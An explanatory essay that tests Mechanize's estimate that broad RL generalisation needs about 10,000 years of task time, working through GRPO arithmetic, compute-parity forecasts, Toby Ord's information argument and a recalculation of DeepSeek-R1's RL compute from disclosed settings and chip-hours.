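# Estimating how much reinforcement learning is needed for broad capability across tasks

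## The estimate and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the attempts that score well. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. A model that practises maths problems in this way gets better at them, but it is much less clear whether it also gets better at tasks it never practised, and how much practice that would take.

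In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (June 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, then at the San Francisco start-up Mechanize, predicted that RL would soon have a "GPT-3 moment", after which models would pick up entirely new tasks from a few examples. They estimated that reaching this point would take roughly 10,000 years of task time, meaning the time skilled people would need to do every distinct training task once. The model's repeated attempts at a task don't add to this total.

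In 2025, developers were training models by RL on a small number of environments, and the resulting skills transferred poorly to other tasks. Barnett and colleagues argued that greater scale and variety should fix this in RL because they had fixed the same problem in pretraining. For the scale, they took the compute that leading developers then used for pretraining, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the unit in which developers count training compute.) They estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and about six years of task time. Multiplying both figures by a thousand matched the pretraining compute and gave 6,000 years of task time, which they rounded to 10,000, the nearest order of magnitude. They acknowledged that the estimate is rough and that they had little data on how often future models would repeat each task. A larger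 gap is that the calculation converts compute into human time but doesn't predict performance on new tasks. The belief that this much RL would produce broad capability rests on the analogy with GPT-3.

The authors also had a financial interest in the answer. Mechanize describes itself as a company that builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories, so it stands to benefit if RL needs thousands of years of new task time. The essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs building these environments. This interest is a reason to check the estimate's inputs, most of which outsiders can check, but not to dismiss the estimate. At least one large buyer has since taken the firm's expertise seriously. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed a report that Google was negotiating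 to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. By September, Google had completed a deal for the talent, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relied on Business Insider. The article said that Besiroglu had moved to Google DeepMind, that more than a dozen engineers had reportedly gone too, and that Mechanize was expected to continue without them.

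### What GPT-3 changed

Before 2020, a developer who wanted a language model to answer trivia questions fine-tuned a pretrained model, which means training it further on examples of that one task. A typical task needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and each new task needed a new set. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They left its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) unchanged after pretraining and put the task in the prompt, using either an instruction alone, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

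OpenAI had already tried the method on GPT-3's predecessor, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues kept the method but greatly increased the scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. With examples in the prompt, it scored 29.9% on the same test. The team also trained seven smaller versions and found that the advantage of having examples in the prompt often grew with model size. Barnett and colleagues expect RL to repeat this pattern, in which a weak general ability becomes useful through scale.

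GPT-3 beat models fine-tuned for a particular task on some tests and lost to them on others. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 71.2%, while the best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up scored 60.5%. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned model scored higher, 36.6% to 29.9%, and GPT-3 did poorly at some kinds of reading comprehension. Barnett and colleagues recall it as "often outperforming carefully fine-tuned models", but Brown and colleagues claimed only that, with examples in the prompt, it was sometimes competitive with them and occasionally better. Taken literally, a GPT-3 moment would therefore be a fairly modest event, in which one model does passably at many tasks nobody trained it for and beats the fine-tuned models at some of them.

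Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognised a kind of task that had already appeared in its training text. The same question arises with RL. The usual safeguard is to test generalisation on held-out tasks, which developers keep out of training, but keeping them out is difficult. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test questions from the training text, missed some because of a bug in the filter, and could not afford to train the model again.

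### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, which is 9. The model meets this problem in an environment, which is a task setting with instructions, tools and an automatic way of scoring the result. If the task were to repair a faulty program, the environment would hold the code, the means to run it and a set of tests. For the remainder problem, it holds little more than the question and a checker that compares the model's final answer with 9. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, define the terms differently. They count the scoring as part of the task, and they say that most maths problems need no environment because the model uses no tools.

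The model then generates a group of rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first token of reasoning to the answer, and the group size is the number of rollouts the model makes each time the task comes up. Suppose the group size is 16. The attempts differ because the model draws each token partly at random. Say four of them use the fact that the remainders of powers of 7 divided by 13 repeat every 12 steps, reduce the exponent from 100 to 4, and get 9. The other twelve make a mistake, perhaps treating the cycle as 13 steps long, which gives 8. The checker scores each of the four correct attempts 1 and each of the other twelve 0.

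Next comes the adjustment. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each rollout competes with its own group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which *R* is the score of one rollout:

advantage = (*R* − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers, and it limits the size of each update. A correct rollout has a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct. If only one rollout in sixteen had been right, its advantage would have been about +3.87. All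 the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a rollout that reaches 9 by a lucky guess gets the same advantage as one that proves the answer.

Comparing attempts within a group was a way to make training cheaper. Earlier methods trained a second network alongside the model to predict how well it would do, and judged each attempt against that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped the second network and used the group's average score instead. This requires many attempts at every problem, and the model learns nothing from a group of sixteen rollouts if all are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the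 time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The right group size therefore depends on how difficult the task is. On a task that the model solves 2% of the time, a group of 16 has about a 28% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 about 73%. Group size also depends on the compute budget. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute among problems, rollouts per problem and training steps, and found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the budget. An estimate that reuses an old group size for a far larger run may therefore be wrong in a predictable direction.

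In practice, a training step handles a batch of many problems at once. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of training tasks, and developers may train the model for more than one. Pretraining is also measured in epochs, and the number can be fractional and differ between data sources. Over its 300 billion tokens of training, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but saw less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

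### Compute, task time and practice

Because of these repetitions, three similar-sounding quantities differ. Task time counts each distinct task once. Total practice is task time multiplied by group size and by the number of epochs. It equals the hours people would need to make every attempt themselves. Training compute is the arithmetic the chips perform during training.

A set of 1,000 five-minute tasks has a task time of 5,000 minutes, or 83 hours. With 16 rollouts per task in each of 2 epochs, the model makes 32,000 attempts, which come to 2,667 hours of practice. The other two rows of the table show two ways of quadrupling that practice.

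| Distinct tasks | Group size | Epochs | Rollouts | Task time | Total practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 2 | 32,000 | 83 hours | 2,667 hours |
| 1,000 | 64 | 2 | 128,000 | 83 hours | 10,667 hours |
| 4,000 | 16 | 2 | 128,000 | 333 hours | 10,667 hours |

If the rollouts are equally long, the second and third runs use the same amount of compute. But the third requires four times as many problems to be written, and only the third exposes the model to anything new. Barnett and colleagues hope that variety will produce generalisation, so task time is the more useful figure for their purpose. Even so, it is only a loose proxy for variety, since ten thousand near-identical sums add up to a lot of task time.

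To get from practice to compute one needs to know how much the model writes. Tokens per human minute are the tokens a model generates in a rollout, divided by the minutes a person would need for the task. If the model spends 10,000 tokens on a five-minute problem, the rate is 2,000, and the first run in the table generates 320 million tokens. The whole relation is then a product:

training compute = task time in minutes × group size × epochs × tokens per human minute × FLOP per token

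The last factor covers both generating a token and learning from it, and it grows with model size. Barnett and colleagues said they assumed similar group sizes and epochs for the larger run. Their proportion also requires the last two factors to stay constant, which they did not mention. If future models write ten times as many tokens for each minute of human work, the same compute would correspond to a tenth of the task time.

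None of these factors is fixed. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which the same three authors published two months after the first essay, calculates what a laboratory spends on compute for each task. It assumes 64 rollouts per group and five uses of each task across research and production runs, so each task is attempted 320 times, though its human time counts only once.

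Developers do not always publish their training compute, so an outsider may have to estimate it from the hardware. The estimate depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in ten hours at 30% utilisation.

A continuous year is 8,760 hours of work without pause. A person-year is one person's working year, about 2,000 hours. One continuous year therefore contains 4.38 person-years, and any comparison that mixes the two units is off by that factor. Barnett and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1's six years in continuous years, so the thousands of years they projected from that figure are also continuous years.

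### The steps of an estimate

An estimate of this kind has five steps, and each step after the first uses the result of the previous one.

1. Choose a target: the amount of RL at which one expects broad capability to appear. Barnett and colleagues chose the compute of a leading pretraining run.
2. Measure a reference run, a past training run with known compute and tasks from which to project a larger one. Theirs was DeepSeek-R1.
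3. Scale the reference run up to the target, and correct for any factor in the product above that is likely to change on the way.
4. Express the result in human time, which requires a figure for how long each task would take a skilled person and a choice between continuous years and person-years.
5. Test the projection, both against measurements of how performance grows with RL compute and against results on held-out tasks. The June 2025 essay stops short of this step.

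## Choosing the scale to aim at

Barnett and colleagues compare their figure of 10,000 years of task time with the tens of thousands of years that people would need to write out the text GPT-3 was trained on. The closeness of the two figures doesn't show that both are right, because the writing time measures human effort, while the 10,000 years come from matching budgets. Either could have been a hundred times larger without affecting the other.

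### Matching GPT-3's text

At about three-quarters of an English word per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 225 billion words. Typing that many words without stopping would take one person about 10,700 years at 40 words a minute, or 21,400 years at 20. At 2,000 working hours a year, these come to about 47,000 and 94,000 person-years. Barnett and colleagues assumed "typical human writing speeds" without giving a figure.

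People who compose text also stop to think, look things up and revise. At 500 finished words an hour, writing GPT-3's training text would take 51,000 years without a break. Counting only distinct text would lower the estimate, because GPT-3 was trained on some sources more than once and so saw less than 300 billion tokens of distinct text. Assumptions about human authors can change the target about fivefold. If everyone typed twice as fast, for example, the target would halve, even though GPT-3 would have learned just as much.

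Matching GPT-3 in compute is a different target from matching it in human hours. A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 FLOP per weight per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used about twice as much, with six years of task time. RL had already passed GPT-3's compute before Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay, and their target of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1,900 times GPT-3's. Using GPT-3 to set the scale therefore requires measuring in human hours.

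### What a year of practice can teach

Matching human hours makes sense only if a year of task practice teaches a model about as much as a year of writing. There is good reason to doubt this, because pretraining checks the model's prediction against a correct answer at every token, while in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and get a single score at the end.

Toby Ord measured this difference in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn from each one. A model well into pretraining has about 3 bits left, because it can guess a good deal from context.

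A rollout with a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a fair length for a rollout in the first generation of reasoning models, and guessed a million for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By these figures, RL provides between a thirty-thousandth and a three-millionth as much information per token as pretraining. A rollout averages a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 25%, as in the remainder problem, it averages 0.81 bits, and at 2% only 0.14.

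However, the Mechanize comparison is per year of human time, which makes the gap smaller because the model attempts each task many times. The table assumes 3 bits per token of text, 16 rollouts per task, and one full bit from every rollout.

| One continuous year of | Amount | Most the model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Writing at 40 words a minute | 28 million tokens | 84 million bits |
| Five-minute tasks | 105,120 tasks | 1.7 million bits |
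| 90-minute tasks | 5,840 tasks | 93,000 bits |
| 160-hour tasks | 55 tasks | 880 bits |

A year of writing offers 50 times as much information as a year of five-minute tasks and about 96,000 times as much as a year of month-long tasks. This is a difficulty for Barnett and colleagues, who want models to practise work comparable to "month-long human development efforts". Longer tasks provide less information per year unless their scoring is more detailed.

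The amount of information a model receives is evidently a poor guide to its capability, so matching the information in pretraining can't be the right target either. For GPT-3's text, that would take about 535,000 years of five-minute tasks. At the rates in the table, DeepSeek-R1's six years supplied at most 10 million bits. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At 3 bits per token, that is 44 trillion bits. RL supplied less than a millionth as much information as pretraining, yet it turned an ordinary language model into one that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks.

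Ord notes that his figures are ceilings, and that a model may fall well short of the ceiling in pretraining. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters very little. Partial credit can raise the ceiling, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

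DeepSeek now gives its final model much more detailed feedback. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes first training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL. DeepSeek then trains a single model to match the specialists' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every token of the single model's own outputs. This step replaced the stage in which DeepSeek trained earlier versions with RL on all kinds of task together. The feedback covers only what the specialists have already learned, and they still had to learn it from sparse scores.

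Ord suggests that RL has succeeded despite supplying little information because its gains are narrow. RL can take a model very far in one area, as it did with DeepMind's Go and Atari programs, but training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody was targeting, so improvement on one usually came with improvement on others. He expects these shared gains to become less common as developers shift compute to RL. If he is right, more RL would improve the skills that developers train and do little for the rest, which is the opposite of what Barnett and colleagues expect.

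Ord offers this as a hypothesis, and part of his other work gives a reason to doubt it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), he argued that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from their new ability to use much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. Learning to reason at greater length could take very few bits and help with many tasks. Barnett and colleagues also propose training on thousands of environments, whereas the Atari result concerns one game at a time. Experiments are needed to test whether this variety overcomes the problem, since counting bits can't settle it.

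### Matching the pretraining budget

The other target, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the point at which a leading laboratory would use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, usually called compute parity. It doesn't depend on any equivalence between writing and practice. Barnett and colleagues justify it by arguing that compute dominates the cost of training, so RL on this scale should bring large gains "without substantially increasing overall costs". Going from almost no RL to parity does double the compute of the final training run, but that is modest next to the thousandfold increase in RL.

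In May 2025, a month before the Mechanize essay, Josh You of Epoch AI asked how long the same convergence would take. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and shown a chart in which o3 used ten times o1's training compute. Josh You took the chart to refer to RL alone, because the compute it gave for an early version of o1 seemed too small to include pretraining. That version had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already solved about a quarter of the problems in a hard maths competition. He had no absolute figure for either model, so he took a baseline of 6 × 10²³ FLOP from DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1. The largest training runs of any kind were above 10²⁶ FLOP.

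If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs perhaps within a year. Going from R1's figure to 6 × 10²⁶ takes three tenfold jumps, or twelve months at four months each. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which he put at about fourfold a year, so the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months. He also allowed that RL might stall earlier for lack of suitable problems, and that the skills it teaches might not carry over to areas less clear-cut than maths and code.

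The first claim of convergence came on 9 July 2025, nineteen days after the Mechanize essay, when the developer xAI announced that it had used a cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale". In the announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI said the run used more than ten times as much compute as anyone had used for RL before, but gave no figure in FLOP. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that, according to the company, Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. A chart in the launch video had one bar for pretraining and one for RL, and Ord read it as suggesting that the two had become equal.

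If xAI meant that pretraining and RL used equal chip-hours, the two may have differed a good deal in FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while a model is generating rollouts. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, equal chip-hours give RL half the FLOP of pretraining. At the extremes, RL could have anywhere from a seventh to four-thirds of the FLOP of pretraining.

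Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 also casts doubt on the figure of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If RL and pretraining each took half, pretraining used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is equivalent to 2,500 years of task time under the Mechanize conversion, not 6,000. This suggests that Barnett and colleagues set parity about twice as high as the largest known run of the time required. The estimate is uncertain, however, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it rests largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

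### What developers have disclosed

For most models, even less evidence is available. DeepSeek has published the most useful series of figures. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 5,000 chip-hours for all post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, and 2,664,000 for pretraining. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and described over 1,800 environments with 85,000 prompts for tasks that involve tools. The ratio of post-training to pretraining therefore rose at least fiftyfold, but remained well below one.

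Josh You estimated the RL compute for other developers' models from technical details the developers had published. Nvidia reported 140,000 chip-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which he estimated to be about 10²³ FLOP. The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP. Both models did well on benchmarks, but they had first been trained on worked solutions written by stronger reasoning models.

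| Model | Stage counted | Size relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | All post-training | 0.2% | Published chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | RL | About 20% | Outside estimate |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | RL | Under 0.01% | Estimate from published details |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | RL | Under 1% | Estimate from published chip-hours |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | RL | "Pretraining scale" | Company's claim, no figure |
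| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | All post-training | Over 10% | Company's statement |

These shares don't all measure the same thing. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from the R1 series of models, but the 5,000 chip-hours cover only its own post-training. The problem is larger for V4, whose final model learned from more than ten specialists. The last stage alone would include little or no RL, but the total might be large if every specialist's training is counted.

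The largest American laboratories disclose less. Ord notes that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its published charts of o1's training. In November 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity between reinforcement learning and pretraining compute but were probably not far off. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports a compatible view with growth rates. According to the article, most language models until late 2024 used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, and post-training compute had since grown too fast for that pace to last much more than another year.

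One developer may already have gone past parity. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the makers of the coding tool Cursor said that post-training their model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. This account is second-hand, and the model was trained mainly for coding.

Josh You's forecast therefore looks roughly right on timing for xAI, if the company's account is accurate, and plausible but unconfirmed for its main rivals. His prediction that growth would slow to fourfold is harder to check, because doing so would require a series of absolute figures from the same developer.

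### What parity leaves open

Parity marks a real change in how expensive it is to scale RL further. Ord illustrates this with a laboratory whose RL stage adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Scaling RL tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining cost, a barely noticeable increase. At parity, the same scaling raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, a 5.5-fold increase. A laboratory therefore has good reason to expand RL quickly up to about parity and to think harder beyond it, but this reasoning is based only on cost and not on how well the model does on new tasks.

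Parity also requires a different amount of task time for each developer. DeepSeek-V4's larger version has 49 billion weights active for each token and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 10²⁵ FLOP. On the Mechanize conversion, DeepSeek would match that with about 100 years of task time. It would be strange if one company needed 100 years for generalisation and another needed 6,000 because the second had used more compute for pretraining. The target would also rise over time. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and if pretraining kept that pace, 6,000 years of task time would become 30,000 after twelve months.

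Finally, a laboratory could reach parity without adding new tasks, by running more or longer rollouts on the tasks it already has. The Mechanize projection assumes instead that the extra compute goes into new tasks.

The argument for the target is that capability has tended to increase with scale, often before anyone could explain why. According to Ord, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, and users kept finding abilities that the developers hadn't known were there. Anyone who waited in 2019 for proof that scale would produce these abilities would have waited too long. RL has had similar early successes. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, to post-training and more RL compute alone, on the same base model. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same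 performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

This record is good evidence that a thousandfold increase in RL would have a substantial effect. It is weaker evidence that the effect would be broad, because the best-documented gains are in maths and programming, which the laboratories also trained on. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord that is more hopeful about RL than he is, notes that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to new domains. This would be expected if skills did not yet transfer well enough for laboratories to skip training in each new domain.

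Not long before the Mechanize essay, Barnett expected narrower results. Writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, he predicted that RL would soon produce models with superhuman ability at tasks whose answers are easy to check, while most economically valuable work lagged behind. In the Mechanize essay, he and his co-authors expect models to adapt to "entirely new tasks", but evidently not to every kind, since they doubt that models trained by rebuilding existing software would be competent at management or at planning outside software.

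### A direct target

It would be better to choose a target capability and then find what scale of RL it requires. For example, the target could be for a model to complete half of a set of hour-long professional tasks, drawn from ten occupations absent from its RL training, with no more than ten worked examples in the prompt. The exact numbers are debatable, but the target should specify how unfamiliar the tasks are, how long they take people and how much help the model gets, because a model could pass easily if any of these were left unspecified.

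A success rate also needs a baseline. One is the same model before RL, because pretraining may already have taught it a good deal about the ten occupations. Another is a specialist model trained by RL on those occupations. GPT-3 became known for sometimes matching models fine-tuned for a specific task, so a fair equivalent for RL would be a general model that comes close to the specialists, and sometimes beats them, without RL training on those occupations.

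To find the scale, a laboratory could train copies of one base model with 10, 100 and 1,000 years of varied task time and plot the success rate on the held-out tasks. At DeepSeek-R1's ratio of compute to task time, the three runs would take about 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest would use a fifth of the compute Epoch estimates for Grok 4. A fourth run could use as much compute as the largest on a tenth of the tasks, repeating each ten times as often. If it did as well as the largest run on the held-out tasks, the extra variety would have added nothing, and task time would be the wrong quantity to estimate.

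## Measuring a reference run: DeepSeek-R1

Barnett and colleagues based their projection on estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL compute and six years of task time. The compute estimate matches one that Ege Erdil, a co-author, had made in early 2025 for Epoch AI's newsletter. They got the six years by assuming five minutes for each of 600,000 maths problems. DeepSeek has since published enough to check both estimates, and both are much too high.

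DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1, from the same pretrained base. It made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek started again from the base to make R1. It fine-tuned the base on a few thousand readable worked solutions and applied RL, then fine-tuned the base on a much larger set and applied RL again. Erdil's calculation covers R1-Zero, where most of the RL took place.

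### Erdil's calculation

Erdil multiplied six numbers:

steps × questions per step × group size × tokens per rollout × active weights × FLOP per weight per token

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

He read the 8,000 steps, or weight updates, from the figures in DeepSeek's paper. He estimated the average rollout length of 4,000 tokens from a chart of rollout length during training. The 37 billion is the number of weights that the base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses for each token. The model has 671 billion weights in total but sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks.

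Generating a token accounts for about 4 of the 8 FLOP per active weight. Generation normally takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, but DeepSeek-V3 also does an unusual amount of arithmetic to relate each new token to the earlier ones. Erdil estimated that this adds about 2 more at a length of 4,000 tokens. Working out how to change each weight takes the remaining 4.

The paper he was reading did not give the number of questions per step or the group size. He used 1,024 questions per step and a group size of 64, both taken from earlier DeepSeek work, probably *DeepSeekMath*, which trained a far smaller model with 7 billion weights. He called these two inputs the largest source of uncertainty and noted that using 512 questions per step would halve the estimate.

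These inputs imply 524 million rollouts and 2.1 trillion tokens. Erdil checked whether such a run was practical. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, generating 8,000 rollouts of 4,000 tokens one after another would take seven or eight days. At DeepSeek's full price to customers, generating 2.1 trillion tokens would cost about $2.2 million. Both results were plausible, but neither check would have revealed a wrong batch size, because the first doesn't depend on the number of rollouts per step and the second assumes the 2.1 trillion total is correct.

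### The settings DeepSeek disclosed

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature* in September 2025, contains the missing settings. DeepSeek's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), now contains them too.

| R1-Zero | Erdil's inputs | Disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
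| Group size | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens, at 4,000 per rollout | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP, at 8 per weight per token | 6.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ |

Erdil overestimated the number of rollouts by a factor of nearly 100. His figure for the steps was slightly low, so all of the excess comes from the two inputs he borrowed.

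The cause may be an ambiguity in the term "batch size". Guo and colleagues' batch size of 512 counts rollouts (32 questions with 16 rollouts each). If the earlier figure of 1,024 also counted rollouts, it meant 16 questions with 64 rollouts each, and Erdil counted the factor of 64 twice. Without the extra factor, his estimate would have been about 10²² FLOP, close to the last line of the table.

The figure of 4,000 tokens per rollout is still Erdil's, and the true average was probably higher. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Rollouts suddenly became longer when it raised the limit. But longer rollouts can't account for the difference, because even if every one had run to its limit, R1-Zero would have generated 211 billion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's total.

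### What the hardware allows

The number of hours the chips ran gives a second estimate, which doesn't require information about rollouts. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reports training R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. That is about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

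With numbers stored in 16 bits, an H800 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The ceiling for all the hours together is therefore

147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is already below Erdil's figure, which was for R1-Zero alone. The ceiling for R1-Zero's 101,000 hours is 3.6 × 10²³.

Using 8-bit numbers raises the ceiling. They are less precise than 16-bit numbers, but a chip can process about twice as many per second, and each operation still counts as one FLOP. DeepSeek used them for part of V3's pretraining, and developers can also combine the two formats within RL. Josh You of Epoch AI notes that Nvidia generated the rollouts for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model in 8 bits and updated the weights in 16. If R1-Zero had used 8-bit numbers for everything, its ceiling would be about 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10²³ would then be possible,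 but only if the chips ran at more than 80% utilisation for eight days. By Erdil's own estimate, DeepSeek reached about 23% in pretraining, which is easier to run efficiently than RL.

A realistic estimate has to assume lower utilisation. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit rate, as Josh You assumed for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, R1-Zero used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's range for RL, 5 to 20%, gives 1.8 × 10²² to 7.3 × 10²² FLOP. All these estimates are well above the 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP calculated from the disclosed settings. For that lower figure to be right, the chips would have to have run at only 1.7% of their peak.

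### Reconciling the two estimates

Part of the gap comes from computation that the 8 FLOP figure leaves out. According to DeepSeek's supplement, a slightly older copy of the model processes every finished rollout, and the algorithm uses this copy to keep the model from changing too fast. This takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. The model in training would normally also process the rollout again before each update, which adds another 2 and brings the total to about 12.

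If rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic for attention would double, bringing the total to about 14 FLOP per weight per token. Under these assumptions, R1-Zero used about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, at a utilisation of 6%, which is just inside Epoch AI's range.

Waiting for long rollouts could easily explain utilisation this low. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, one per update, so the 10,400 steps required 650 rounds of generation. Each round lasts until its longest rollout finishes. At 50 tokens a second, a rollout that reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens takes about 11 minutes, and one that reaches 65,536 takes 22. If one rollout in each round reached the limit, generation would take 143 of the run's 198 hours, and most of the chips would be nearly idle for much of that time. DeepSeek used a technique that speeds up the longest rollouts, so the real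 delay was probably shorter. The system also spent time moving models in and out of the chips' memory between phases.

| Estimate of R1-Zero's compute | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, all arithmetic in 8 bits | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| Erdil's inputs | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| Ceiling, all arithmetic in 16 bits | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Chip-hours at 30% utilisation | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Chip-hours at 5 to 20% utilisation | 1.8 to 7.3 × 10²² |
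| Disclosed rollouts, 8,000 tokens, 14 FLOP | 2.2 × 10²² |
| Disclosed rollouts, 4,000 tokens, 8 FLOP | 6.3 × 10²¹ |

The best estimate for R1-Zero is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, though it could be off by a factor of three in either direction. The 30% figure deserves less weight because it is carried over from pretraining by habit and would require rollouts averaging far more than 8,000 tokens. R1's RL used 40% as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's, so RL for the two models together took perhaps 3 × 10²² FLOP.

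This reverses the comparison with GPT-3. DeepSeek's RL used about a tenth of the compute of GPT-3's whole training run, not twice as much. The estimate of RL compute also falls from about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining FLOP to about 1%. The figure in chip-hours is higher, at about 5%, because the chips did much less arithmetic per hour during RL than during pretraining.

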